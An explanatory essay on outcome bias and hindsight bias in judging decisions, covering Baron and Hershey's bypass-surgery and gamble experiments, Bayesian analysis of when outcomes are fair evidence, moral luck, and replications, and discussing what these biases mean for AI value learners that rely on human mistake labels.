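# Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias in Judging Other People's Decisions

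## Decisions, outcomes and the use of mistake labels

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a past decision and already know how it turned out. People with outcome bias rate the same decision as better when it ended well than when it ended badly. People with hindsight bias overestimate how probable or foreseeable the result was beforehand. Long before either bias was named, the Port-Royal *Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, included a passage criticizing people who condemn a wise choice because chance spoiled it. Psychologists were measuring hindsight bias by the 1970s, and *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reported five experiments on outcome bias.

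One of their cases concerns a man of 55 with a heart condition. Chest pain has made him give up work he enjoyed, and it interferes with travel. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The two versions of the case are the same except that the operation succeeds in one and the man dies in the other. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind the physician's decision on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

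The physician had the same patient, figures and options in both versions. *Decision quality* means how good a choice was given the chooser's aims and the information available when choosing. The *chooser* here is the physician, and the *observer* is a third party who judges the decision afterwards. The quality of a choice under risk depends on the probabilities of the possible results and how much the chooser values each. Baron and Hershey quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". In the bypass case, the man can expect ten more years, in pain, without the operation. If the figure of 70 describes patients who survive the operation, having it gives him a 92% chance of about fifteen years and an 8% chance of none, or roughly 13.8 years on average. Someone who dreads an early death more than he values the later years could still reasonably refuse, and Baron and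 Hershey picked the 8% after pilot tests so that the choice would look hard. The decision's quality is the same in both versions because it doesn't depend on how the operation turned out.

Baron and Hershey also sort the information about a case by who has it. *Actor information* is what only the chooser knew at the time, such as a physician's observation that the patient was unusually frail. *Judge information* is what only the observer knows when judging, and *joint information* is what both know. In the bypass case, the death rate and the life expectancies are joint information and the outcome is judge information. There is no actor information, because the subjects understood that they had everything relevant that the physician had. The experiment depends on this. If a chooser might have known something that the observer does not, a bad outcome can be fair evidence of it, and an observer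 who rates the decision lower may be reasoning well. Strictly defined, outcome bias is rating the same decision differently because of its outcome when the observer can learn nothing more about the decision from that outcome.

Hindsight bias is the error of judging an event to have been more probable or foreseeable once one knows that it happened. People can make this error without judging anyone's decision. In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, as Baron and Hershey describe them, subjects read a scenario and gave probabilities for its possible endings. Some learned an ending first, then estimated the probability that they or other people would have given it without that knowledge. Their estimates were higher than those of subjects who didn't know the ending.

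### Two routes from the outcome to the verdict

An outcome can therefore affect a verdict in two ways, which Baron and Hershey set out in a small diagram, redrawn here:

```
outcome ----------------------------------> verdict on
   |                                        the decision
   |                                            ^
   +---> judged probability of the outcome -----+
```

Along the lower route, the observer learns that the man died, comes to believe that the risk of death was much higher than 8%, and condemns the physician for taking it. The condemnation would make sense if the risk had been that high, so the error is in the observer's estimate of the probability. Along the upper route, the observer accepts the 8% and still thinks less of the decision. One mechanism Baron and Hershey propose for this is attention. The man's death makes the observer focus on the risk of death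 as an argument against operating, and the observer keeps focusing on it when trying to think the case through afresh, even though the argument was equally good in the version where the man lived.

Separating outcome bias from hindsight bias takes some care. If an experimenter leaves the odds vague and people judge a decision more harshly after a bad outcome, either bias could be responsible, and so could a fair inference about what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey stated the odds to rule out hindsight bias, though they concede that some subjects may not have believed the odds they were given. Outside the laboratory nobody states the odds so clearly, so both biases can operate at once, and together they could distort a judgment more than either would alone. In 1988 Baron and Hershey thought it likely that hindsight bias distorts judgments of decisions, but said that nobody had yet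 shown it.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

Courts, regulators and voters have always had to judge decisions after the event. A newer use for such verdicts comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. A *value learner* is a system that infers a person's preferences from what they do or say, so that it can act on those preferences. People make mistakes, and a learner that takes every action at face value will record those mistakes as preferences. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may classify irrationalities as values and then optimise for them. The natural remedy seems to be to give the system *mistake labels*, which are observers' recorded verdicts on whether a choice was a mistake.

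A toy case in *Anchoring vs Taste*, a post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests why even a clever learner could not find mistakes just by watching for long enough. An agent watches a film scene and then says what it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one scenario, somebody in the film spins a wheel that stops at £0.01 or £100, and the agent offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In the other, somebody bites into the bar, which turns out to have nuts or not, and the agent offers £1 for the bar without nuts and £3 for the bar with them. Most people would call the effect of the wheel a bias (psychologists call it anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) and the effect of the nuts a taste, even though the agent makes the same offers in both scenarios.

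Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version. They split a person into two parts. The *reward*, R, is what the person wants, written as a number for every action in every situation. The *planner*, p, is how the person chooses, written as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, which is the full list of what the person does in each situation. The planner includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer can see only the policy, π, so any planner and reward for which p(R) = π fit the observations perfectly. For every policy and every reward, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns π, which proves the theorem.

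A less artificial planner than that one causes just as much trouble. Define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), and the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour. Armstrong had already listed a fully rational and a fully anti-rational planner as such a pair in an October 2017 post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Suppose that the bypass patient makes the decision himself and has the operation, and count a year of life as one point. On the first reading, he wants to live and is rational, so he chooses the operation, which scores 13.8, over refusal, which scores 10. On the second, he wants to die soon and is anti-rational, meaning that he always picks the worst option by his own values. The operation now scores −13.8 and refusal −10, so he again chooses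 the operation. Every other choice he makes can be read in the same two ways. Watching him for longer does not help, since the ambiguity remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the policy completely.

The usual way to rule out an implausible hypothesis like the anti-rational man is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. By that measure the anti-rational man is barely more complicated than the rational one, because describing him takes only two more minus signs. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair can be. One combines a planner that picks the action with the highest reward with a reward that gives a point for whatever the person does, so the person never makes a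 mistake. A sensible pair has to specify which biases affect whom and how strongly, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones. This claim about length is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, but the comparison between the rational and anti-rational man does not depend on it. The formal results assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short.

An appendix to the same paper considers evidence from inside the chooser's head as well as from behaviour. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead to the same call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might see whether she relied on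 the cards or on Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent his manner, which again requires interpretation.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) still lists this difficulty among the drawbacks of learning from demonstrations. In the method it surveys, people judge a system's behaviour, and it lists as an advantage that they do not have to demonstrate anything well themselves. The method therefore depends more on how well people judge.

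### Where the missing assumption might come from

People tell wishes from mistakes every day, although the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must be relying on a *normative assumption*, one that cannot be deduced from behaviour and that favours one split into planner and reward over another. *What are biases, anyway?*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives two familiar examples. Anyone who infers preferences from a person's actions, as economists do with revealed preferences, assumes that the person is fully rational, and anyone who relies on stated preferences assumes that the statements are accurate.

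Armstrong has put most hope in people's judgements of each other. In *Three anchorings* he observes that people very often agree about when others, or they themselves, are being irrational. In *Humans interpreting humans* he attributes this to people using the same kind of cognitive machinery to assess each other, and much of it to assess themselves. Nearly everyone accepts, for instance, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. He therefore proposes the normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that person's actual preferences and rationality. If so, mistake labels provide information about both that behaviour alone does not.

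The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, where people disagreed about the rational answer and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. They conclude that any particular split of a person into planner and reward carries information about whoever made the split, including how someone had presented the issue to them. Including the outcome in the description of a case is one way of presenting the issue.

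Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considered labelling only a few examples. Someone labels a particular case of anchoring as a bias, adds a few general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational, and lets the learner generalise. In his optimistic scenario, the labels help the learner form a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction as information about preferences, rather than only as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too tangled for this. The learner goes wrong soon after it leaves the labelled examples, and each correction gets it only a little further. Armstrong lists hindsight bias among the biases that seem quite unlike anchoring, which a labeller would probably start with.

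In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggested using people's approval of actions as a second source of information, because what people approve of is often less biased than what they do, or at least differently biased. "Differently biased" is the safer claim, because an observer who judges an action after the event knows something the chooser could not have known.

Armstrong had earlier proposed using the chooser's own regret. If a learner assumes that people's expressions of regret are accurate, then a man who grumbles about a present shows that he would rather have had something else, and the learner can rule out many otherwise possible rewards. *Normative assumptions*, a follow-up of November 2017, separates regret about an outcome from regret about one's own action ("Why didn't I stop to think?"). Regret about the action helps people see themselves as partly irrational, and it comes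 close to a mistake label that choosers attach to their own choices.

But regret depends on outcomes. Regret theory, an account of choice under risk from the early 1980s, defines regret as the difference between what a person got and what the other option would have brought in the same circumstances, so people can anticipate regret but cannot feel it until they know the result. Baron and Hershey suspected that people reproach themselves for bad luck and grow smug about good luck, but they did not test how people judge their own decisions. Counting only regret about actions may not filter out the influence of outcomes either. Another of Armstrong's examples, "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!", is a claim about what the speaker foresaw, and Fischhoff's subjects overestimated how much they had foreseen.

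Armstrong wrote in *Normative assumptions* that a database of labels is "just asking humans again, at a meta level", and that if one group of people acts and another labels, the learner uses the second group's biases to measure the first group's. Shared cognitive machinery does not solve this problem, because the machinery that makes people agree will also make them share errors. Anchoring, his favourite example, is an easy case because no later result in his chocolate scenario makes the offer look wise or foolish. Choices about surgery, investments or safety do have results, and labellers will often know them.

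Most of the people Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count when judging a decision, but their ratings still changed with the outcomes. By the labellers' own standard, then, a label that changes when only the outcome changes is an error. A learner that trusted such labels would find a mistake in one physician's decision and none in another's identical decision. A defender of the labels could reply that a normative assumption cannot be false because it helps to define what counts as a mistake, so if people hold bad luck against a decision, that is simply what they mean by a bad one. That reply would carry more weight if people endorsed the practice. How far anyone can rely on mistake labels depends on whether observers judge the decision or its result.

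## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

Outside the laboratory, observers seldom know everything the decision-maker knew or how carefully they thought, so a bad outcome is often fair evidence against a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that if people know nothing except the outcome, a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident is reasonable first evidence of a bad decision. Identifying outcome bias therefore requires comparing how much an outcome changes people's judgment of a decision with how much it should.

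### How far one death should move an observer

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the answer once the observer has some numbers. Suppose that 20% of surgeons choose their patients carelessly. They operate on people who are too frail, and 20% of their patients die. Careful surgeons lose 8%. The observer knows these figures but not which kind of surgeon made the decision in question. If all surgeons operate equally often, 1,000 operations will on average turn out like this:

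| | Patient dies | Patient survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless surgeons | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Careful surgeons | 64 | 736 | 800 |
| All surgeons | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

Careless surgeons account for 40 of the 104 deaths, so an observer who hears of one death should raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to about 38%. They account for 160 of the 896 survivals, so news of a survival should lower it to about 18%. Written out for the death, the rule is:

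P(careless | death) = P(death | careless) × P(careless) / P(death) = 0.20 × 0.20 / 0.104 ≈ 0.38

The death is evidence of carelessness because it is 2.5 times as likely with a careless surgeon as with a careful one (20% against 8%). A survival is nearly as likely with either (80% against 92%), so it is much weaker evidence. An unbiased observer can therefore react strongly to a failure and hardly at all to a success, which fits Baron and Hershey's remark that nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that went well. But even after the death, the surgeon is more likely to be careful than careless (62% against 38%), so an observer who recorded "mistake" after every death would be wrong more often than right.

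If the observer learns that this patient had an 8% risk of dying and that the surgeon knew it, the death is no longer evidence of carelessness. In the example, careless surgeons lose more patients only because they accept frailer ones, and this patient's risk was 8% whether the surgeon was careful or careless. If, before hearing of the death, the observer thought there was a 20% chance that the surgeon was careless, that estimate should stay at 20%. When the observer has only partial information about the patient, the fair update lies between no change and the update that would be fair without that information, and any movement beyond it is bias. For example, if the patient's file is incomplete and the risk of death given what it shows is 10% with a careless surgeon and 8% with a careful one, the death should raise the estimate from 20% to only about 24%.

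### What the observer has to know already

Baron and Hershey require the observer to have all the chooser's relevant information, but not to know exactly how much the chooser valued each result, because the outcome gives no information about that. A patient's death doesn't show whether he dreaded dying early or cared more about being free of pain. They still count a verdict as biased if it shifts because the observer disbelieves the stated odds without good reason.

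They allow one other proper use of outcomes, which is to teach people the odds for later decisions. Someone who doesn't know how many cards in a deck are red learns a little from each draw, but would learn nothing if they knew the deck was ordinary and replaced each card. This learning can matter only in a series of similar decisions. An observer might fairly criticise a surgeon for ignoring a run of unexpected deaths, but not for deciding to operate the first time without the information that the first death later provided.

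Experiments can easily fail to meet these conditions. Baron and Hershey discuss one from 1981, in which Mitchell and Kalb had nurses read about poor nursing, such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. Knowing the outcome changed the readers' estimates of how probable that outcome had been and how responsible the nurse was. Hindsight bias could explain this, but a fall might also suggest that the patient had been drowsy or restless. If the nurse at the bedside could have noticed that, a harsher judgment would be fair.

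Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, made this kind of criticism of research on the subject, which they argued had not established that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". In the surgical example, this would mean arguing that because careless surgeons tend to lose patients and this surgeon lost one, this surgeon is probably careless. That conclusion is false, since the probability of carelessness is only 38%. But it does follow that carelessness has become more likely, which is all that a defence of judging by outcomes needs. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. That is true of psychology, but anyone who wants to use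 these judgments to label decisions as mistakes has to settle it.

Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, extends the defence to judgments of foreseeability. He uses "hindsight bias" for any rise in an observer's estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to an event, whether or not the rise is an error. If ES(H) is the degree to which the chooser's evidence supported a hypothesis H, and t is some high threshold, the observer shows the effect when

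P(ES(H) > t | H) > P(ES(H) > t)

Hedden gives two reasons why this can be rational. One is that the event is a clue to what evidence the chooser had. Jurors in a mock trial about a train derailment may read expert testimony on the track, but a long-serving railway employee will have seen things that the testimony doesn't cover. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so learning that the train derailed should make the jurors think it more likely that the employee's evidence pointed to a derailment.

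Hedden's other reason applies even when the observer has all the chooser's evidence, because the observer may not be sure what it supports. He imagines someone who has the data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to do one step of the statistical analysis. One way of doing it gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If both seem equally likely to be right, learning that an exposed person got the cancer should raise confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 99.9%. Similarly, an observer who has read the same file as the surgeon could still learn something from a death if they aren't sure what risk the file implies. Experimenters who state the odds, as Baron and Hershey did, tell the observer that risk.

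Hedden calls his defence partial because people may shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or shift them out of a desire for closure or to protect their self-esteem. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, disputes his charge that psychologists have mistaken good reasoning for a fallacy. Gerken restates Hedden's insights as two principles and argues that empirical researchers often recognise them already and use them in their explanations. For example, Baron and Hershey's warning about actor information anticipated Hedden's first reason by three decades.

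Courts face the same problem when they decide what a jury may hear. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, proposes a version of the Bayesian comparison as a test. An outcome is relevant to the extent that it would be more likely if one side's account of the facts were true than if the other's were. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. A majority of the appeals court held that the fact that he was unarmed was irrelevant, because the jury must not know more than the officer had known. The dissenting judges thought it could help jurors decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description. The essay's test favors the dissenters, because witnesses disputed the movement and an unarmed man is less likely to move as if drawing a gun. If a clear film had settled what the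 officer saw, learning that the driver was unarmed would not have helped jurors decide whether the officer was right to shoot.

Outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew. Baron and Hershey make this point, as does Sanchirico (2003) in *Finding Error*. A defendant in a lawsuit usually has such a motive.

### Soundness, competence and blame

People who judge a decision may be asking whether the choice was sound given what the chooser wanted and knew, whether the chooser is competent enough to trust again, or whether the chooser deserves blame or punishment. These questions can have different answers. A competent surgeon can make an unsound choice on a bad day, and a drunk driver who gets home safely has chosen badly even if nobody punishes him.

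When a question is vague, observers have to choose what to judge. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, people called a driver more "responsible" for an accident when it had done more damage. Baron and Hershey would not count this as outcome bias, because "responsible" can refer to blame rather than the quality of the driver's thinking.

Outcomes can be evidence about competence even when the choice was plainly sound. If the surgeon who recommends an operation also performs it, a death may indicate poor surgical skill. When Baron and Hershey asked subjects to rate a physician's competence as a decision maker, they therefore told them that the physician never performed the procedure, had no control over who did, and knew nothing relevant that the subjects didn't. A lower rating after a bad outcome would count as bias only under these conditions.

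A long record is much better evidence of competence than one result, because competence affects many decisions. If each surgeon in the worked example performs 50 operations, a careless one can expect about ten deaths and a careful one about four. An observer who starts out 20% sure that a surgeon is careless should be about 90% sure after ten deaths and less than 2% sure after four. A hospital that compares death rates among similar patients is therefore using outcomes sensibly. In field studies where skill is hard to observe, judging someone more harshly after a failure may also be partly justified.

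### Moral luck

Some philosophers have argued that outcomes can properly affect blame even when they reveal nothing new about the chooser. Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, to which Thomas Nagel replied. Nagel's *Moral Luck* applies the term to cases where people judge someone morally for something that depends significantly on factors beyond that person's control. One of his examples is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself only slightly if he never has to brake hard, but he will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, even though he was equally negligent in both cases.

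Such judgments conflict with the principle that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle. Philosophers who want to keep it have tried to explain the judgments away. One explanation, which applies the Bayesian argument to intentions, is that observers rarely know how committed a would-be murderer was, and success is some evidence of commitment. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Unlike someone who shoots and misses, a murderer is responsible for a death, but the two can be equally blameworthy.

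The encyclopedia also describes experiments by Kneer and Machery, in which people who saw only one version of a case blamed the agent more when the harm was worse. Nearly all of the difference arose because they thought the agent had been more negligent. If that is typical, a carefully worded question won't be enough to separate blame from whether the decision was sound, because the harm changes what people believe about the agent's conduct.

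Nagel thinks that results do affect culpability in a large class of cases, but he also finds it irrational to hold people responsible for the contributions of fate, and he knows of no satisfactory solution. Observers can still judge whether a decision was a mistake without solving this problem, because Nagel distinguishes two assessments of a choice. An observer can make the first in advance, from what the chooser could know, but can make the second only after the outcome, which determines what the chooser has done. Judging the quality of a decision is an assessment of the first kind. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, overall culpability seems to correspond to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. If so, a physician who was not at fault gets no blame however badly the operation ends, and an observer has to judge the fault separately before using the outcome to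 judge culpability.

His political examples are harder to fit into that formula. Someone who launches a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime will be responsible for much useless suffering if it fails, but if it succeeds, Nagel writes, "he will be justified by the outcome." Here the verdict on the choice itself seems to depend on luck. Yet Nagel adds that anyone could have stated beforehand how the verdict would depend on the result. Two revolutionaries who take the same risk for the same reasons would both be justified if they won and condemned if they lost. One may end with a worse moral record, but that is no evidence that they wanted different things or reasoned differently.

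Williams's best-known example shows a problem with using choosers' own regret as a label. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He feels what Williams calls agent-regret, which differs from a bystander's sorrow and includes the thought that it would have been much better had he acted otherwise. Williams thinks the driver's relation to the death is special, and few people would want him to feel nothing. But he made no mistake, so a learner that treated his regret as a sign of one would misjudge his driving.

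### Punishing by results

The deterrence argument for judging by outcomes is more practical. Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely for more severe consequences, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew and severe harm is a clue to negligence. They add that even when a court does know what the person knew, following the general rule may set a clearer precedent for other people.

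A regulator could make the surgeons more careful without judging their individual decisions. Suppose that choosing patients carefully costs a surgeon £600 worth of time per operation, and that the regulator can count deaths but cannot observe care. If the regulator fines surgeons £6,000 for every death, a careless surgeon can expect to pay £1,200 per operation (20% of £6,000) and a careful one £480 (8%). Care saves £720 in fines, which is more than the £600 it costs. However, the fines also give careful surgeons a reason to turn away patients for whom an 8% risk is worth taking.

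This argument is weaker when the authorities can see the risky act themselves. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who shoot at their enemies with equal malice and effort, but only one kills his target. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), a set of teaching notes, reports his view that every rationale for punishment, including deterrence, applies equally to both. Lewis defends punishing the killer more severely on the ground that it amounts to a lottery, in which both men run the same risk of the heavier sentence and the victim's fate serves as the draw. A student in the class objected that this shows at most that such a lottery is acceptable, and gives no reason to want one. Whether or not the objection holds, the defence assumes that Dee and Dum deserve the same treatment, so it doesn't support judging their choices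 differently.

A fine is meant to change what surgeons do next, and it can succeed even if it often falls on people who chose well. A mistake label is supposed to describe the choice itself, which was made before the outcome. In the worked example, 64 of the first 104 fines would fall on careful surgeons. If the fines then persuaded every surgeon to take care, there would still be about 80 deaths in the next 1,000 operations, and so about 80 fines, all for sound decisions. A value learner that treated those fines as mistake labels would wrongly count all of those decisions as mistakes.

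## Experiments on outcome bias with the odds stated

Baron and Hershey designed their experiments so that the outcome would give no information about the quality of the decision. Any consistent difference between ratings after good and bad outcomes therefore counts as outcome bias.

The bypass case comes from their first experiment, in which 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decisions in 15 medical cases on a scale from −3 to 3. A 3 meant that the decision was clearly correct and the opposite would be inexcusable. A 1 meant that it was correct but the opposite would be reasonable too, a 0 meant that the two were equally good, and a −3 meant that the decision was incorrect and inexcusable. Each student saw both versions of a case, placed as far apart in the questionnaire as possible.

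Students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when they ended well than when the same decisions ended badly, a gap of about 12% of the length of the scale. They rated the success higher in 44% of the 140 pairs and the failure higher in 9%. The rest were ties, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey point out that showing people both versions makes a small effect easier to detect but probably also shrinks it.

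The gap was 0.80 when a physician made the decision and 0.48 when the patient did. The patient figure is more relevant to mistake labels, because a value learner mostly needs to interpret choices that people make for themselves. Observers might have blamed physicians for gambling with someone else's life when a patient died, but they also gave patients lower ratings for losing a gamble with their own lives.

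Most of the cases have no agreed right answer, but one group does. A physician must find out which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. Treatment always cures disease A and cures disease B one time in three. Test 1 identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of those with B, while Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. If treating the wrong disease never works, the chance of a cure is the same with either test:

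Test 1: ½ × 0.92 × 1 + ½ × 0.80 × ⅓ ≈ 0.593

Test 2: ½ × 0.86 × 1 + ½ × 0.98 × ⅓ ≈ 0.593

The right rating for choosing Test 1 is therefore 0. When the patient recovered, the students' average rating was −0.07 in one version and −0.22 in another, depending on which disease the test had indicated. When the treatment failed, the averages were −1.30 and −1.35. Although few of the students can have done the calculation, their average ratings were about right after a success and more than a point too harsh after a failure.

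One pair of cases showed no outcome bias. A physician ordered a worthless test, ignored the negative result and treated the patient anyway. Students rated the decision to test at 1.15 when the treatment worked and 1.20 when it didn't. Perhaps the outcome had no effect on the ratings because it clearly didn't depend on the test.

### Winnings that never came

Real medical decisions are rarely as simple as these cases, so subjects might have suspected that the physician knew more than the questionnaire told them. In their third experiment, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know about the odds. Forty people rated 16 gambles on a wider scale, from −30 to 30. In one set, a man who has agreed to look at some holiday property can choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. He learns the result of the gamble whether or not he takes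 it.

| The man's choice | Result of the gamble | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Across the four sets of gambles, people rated a choice to take the riskier option 9.91 points higher when it paid off, which is about 17% of the scale. In the lower half of the table, the man goes home with $200 in both rows, yet people thought better of his decision when he would have lost the gamble. This effect of forgone outcomes averaged 5.03 points. Baron and Hershey compare it to investors who follow a stock they decided not to buy and feel pleased with themselves when it falls.

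### Attention and other explanations

Baron and Hershey's second experiment tested their idea that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. Forty-one people rated 12 medical cases on the longer scale and then scored the importance of particular arguments from 0 (irrelevant) to 30 (decisive). One argument for the operation was that it might succeed, which would be better than ten more years in pain. For each case, Baron and Hershey subtracted the total score of the arguments against the decision from the total for those in favour. If their idea is right, this difference should be higher after a good outcome.

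People gave more weight to arguments on the side the outcome favored when they judged physicians' decisions to operate, but not when they judged patients' decisions to have the same operations or decisions about diagnostic tests. All three groups of decisions showed outcome bias, with gaps of 4.97, 4.15 and 3.50 points, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy. The roulette gambles gave a similarly mixed result. People gave more weight to the arguments on the winning side when the outcome had really happened, but not reliably when it was forgone. Only the physicians' operations supported the related idea that people revise how desirable they think each result is. Attention may explain part of the bias in some cases, but people can show the bias without any measurable shift in the arguments they consider important.

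Baron and Hershey expected the main explanation to be that people learn a generally useful rule, that bad outcomes suggest bad decisions, and apply it even where the stated odds make it useless. They also thought that people might treat luck as a personal trait. None of the experiments tests either idea directly, but some subjects in the fourth experiment and its pilot gave these reasons for using outcomes. One wrote that a good outcome shows that "the physician has good luck with his decisions".

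The second experiment also revealed an error other than outcome bias in people's ratings. In one case, a woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy people. A positive result would raise the probability only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. Since the X-ray cannot justify treatment and has its own costs and dangers, the physician should skip it. People rated a physician who skipped it −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. They rated a physician who ordered it 16.8 and 11.2, respectively. The wrong decision with a bad outcome scored far above the right decision with a good one. Hiding the outcome would have made people's ratings more consistent, but they would still have preferred the wrong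 decision.

### The bypass case after 35 years

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which left less room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Each person read only one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. This change in design meant that participants could not copy an earlier answer or notice that only the ending had changed. People judging decisions outside experiments usually see just one ending too.

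The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Cohen's *d*, which divides such a gap by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for physicians' decisions and 0.77 for patients'. If the ratings followed bell curves, then about 78% of the time a randomly chosen person who read about a success would give the physician a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about a failure. For patients' decisions, the figure would be about 71%. Without any bias, both figures would be 50%.

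Those effects are larger than the ones in 1988, but the two designs are hard to compare. Before rating the decision, the 2023 participants had to answer comprehension questions, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people focus on the outcome, or even guess that they were supposed to use it in their ratings.

The participants' explanations of their ratings contain a hint of the attention mechanism. Some people objected that the patient, not the physician, should have made the decision. That objection is equally valid whether or not the operation works, but in the versions where the physician decided, 29 people raised ethical concerns after a failure and 16 after a success. A bad result may have led people to look for faults in the decision, and the physician's role was one they could find. This may also help explain why failure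 lowered the ratings of physicians' decisions more than those of patients' decisions.

The bypass case was also among the 500 or so questions that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put to 2,058 Americans. They asked it in a first wave of surveys and again in a fourth, which opened about four weeks later, and gave each person the same version both times. The gap between success and failure was 0.78 points in the first wave and 0.60 in the fourth. (Simulations of the same people by a language model showed no significant gap.)

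The two versions in this survey differ in their odds as well as their endings. The risk of death is 8% in the version where the operation succeeds and 2% in the version where the patient dies, a difference that Toubia and colleagues note. By the same calculation as before, the lower risk raises the man's average from about 13.8 years to 14.7. People therefore gave the decision with better odds the worse rating. Anyone who paid attention to the odds should have rated that decision higher, so the outcome probably had more influence than the gap in ratings suggests. It is impossible to say how much more, because nobody rated a version in which the risk was 2% and the patient survived.

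| Study | Chooser | Stated risk of death | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 8% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 8% | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first wave | Physician | 8% (success), 2% (failure) | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
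| Toubia and colleagues, fourth wave | Physician | 8% (success), 2% (failure) | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

In every row but the first, people on average still rated the decision as correct after a failure. These averages don't show how many people switch from "correct" to "incorrect" when the patient dies, which matters to anyone collecting yes-or-no labels of mistakes. That number could be much smaller than the size of the effect suggests if most people only become less enthusiastic about the decision.

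None of these studies asked a group to rate the bypass decision without being told an outcome, so they cannot show whether success inflates the ratings, failure depresses them, or both. This matters when the ratings are used as labels, because if only failure distorts them, a learner could trust the ratings of choices that ended well and discount the others. The case of the two diagnostic tests suggests this, but it rests on 20 students and a calculation of what they should have said.

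The evidence is also narrow. All three studies in the table use the same story about one operation, and their participants judged imaginary people with nothing at stake for anybody. The roulette gambles show that the effect isn't limited to medicine, but not how large it would be for a labeller working through thousands of ordinary choices.

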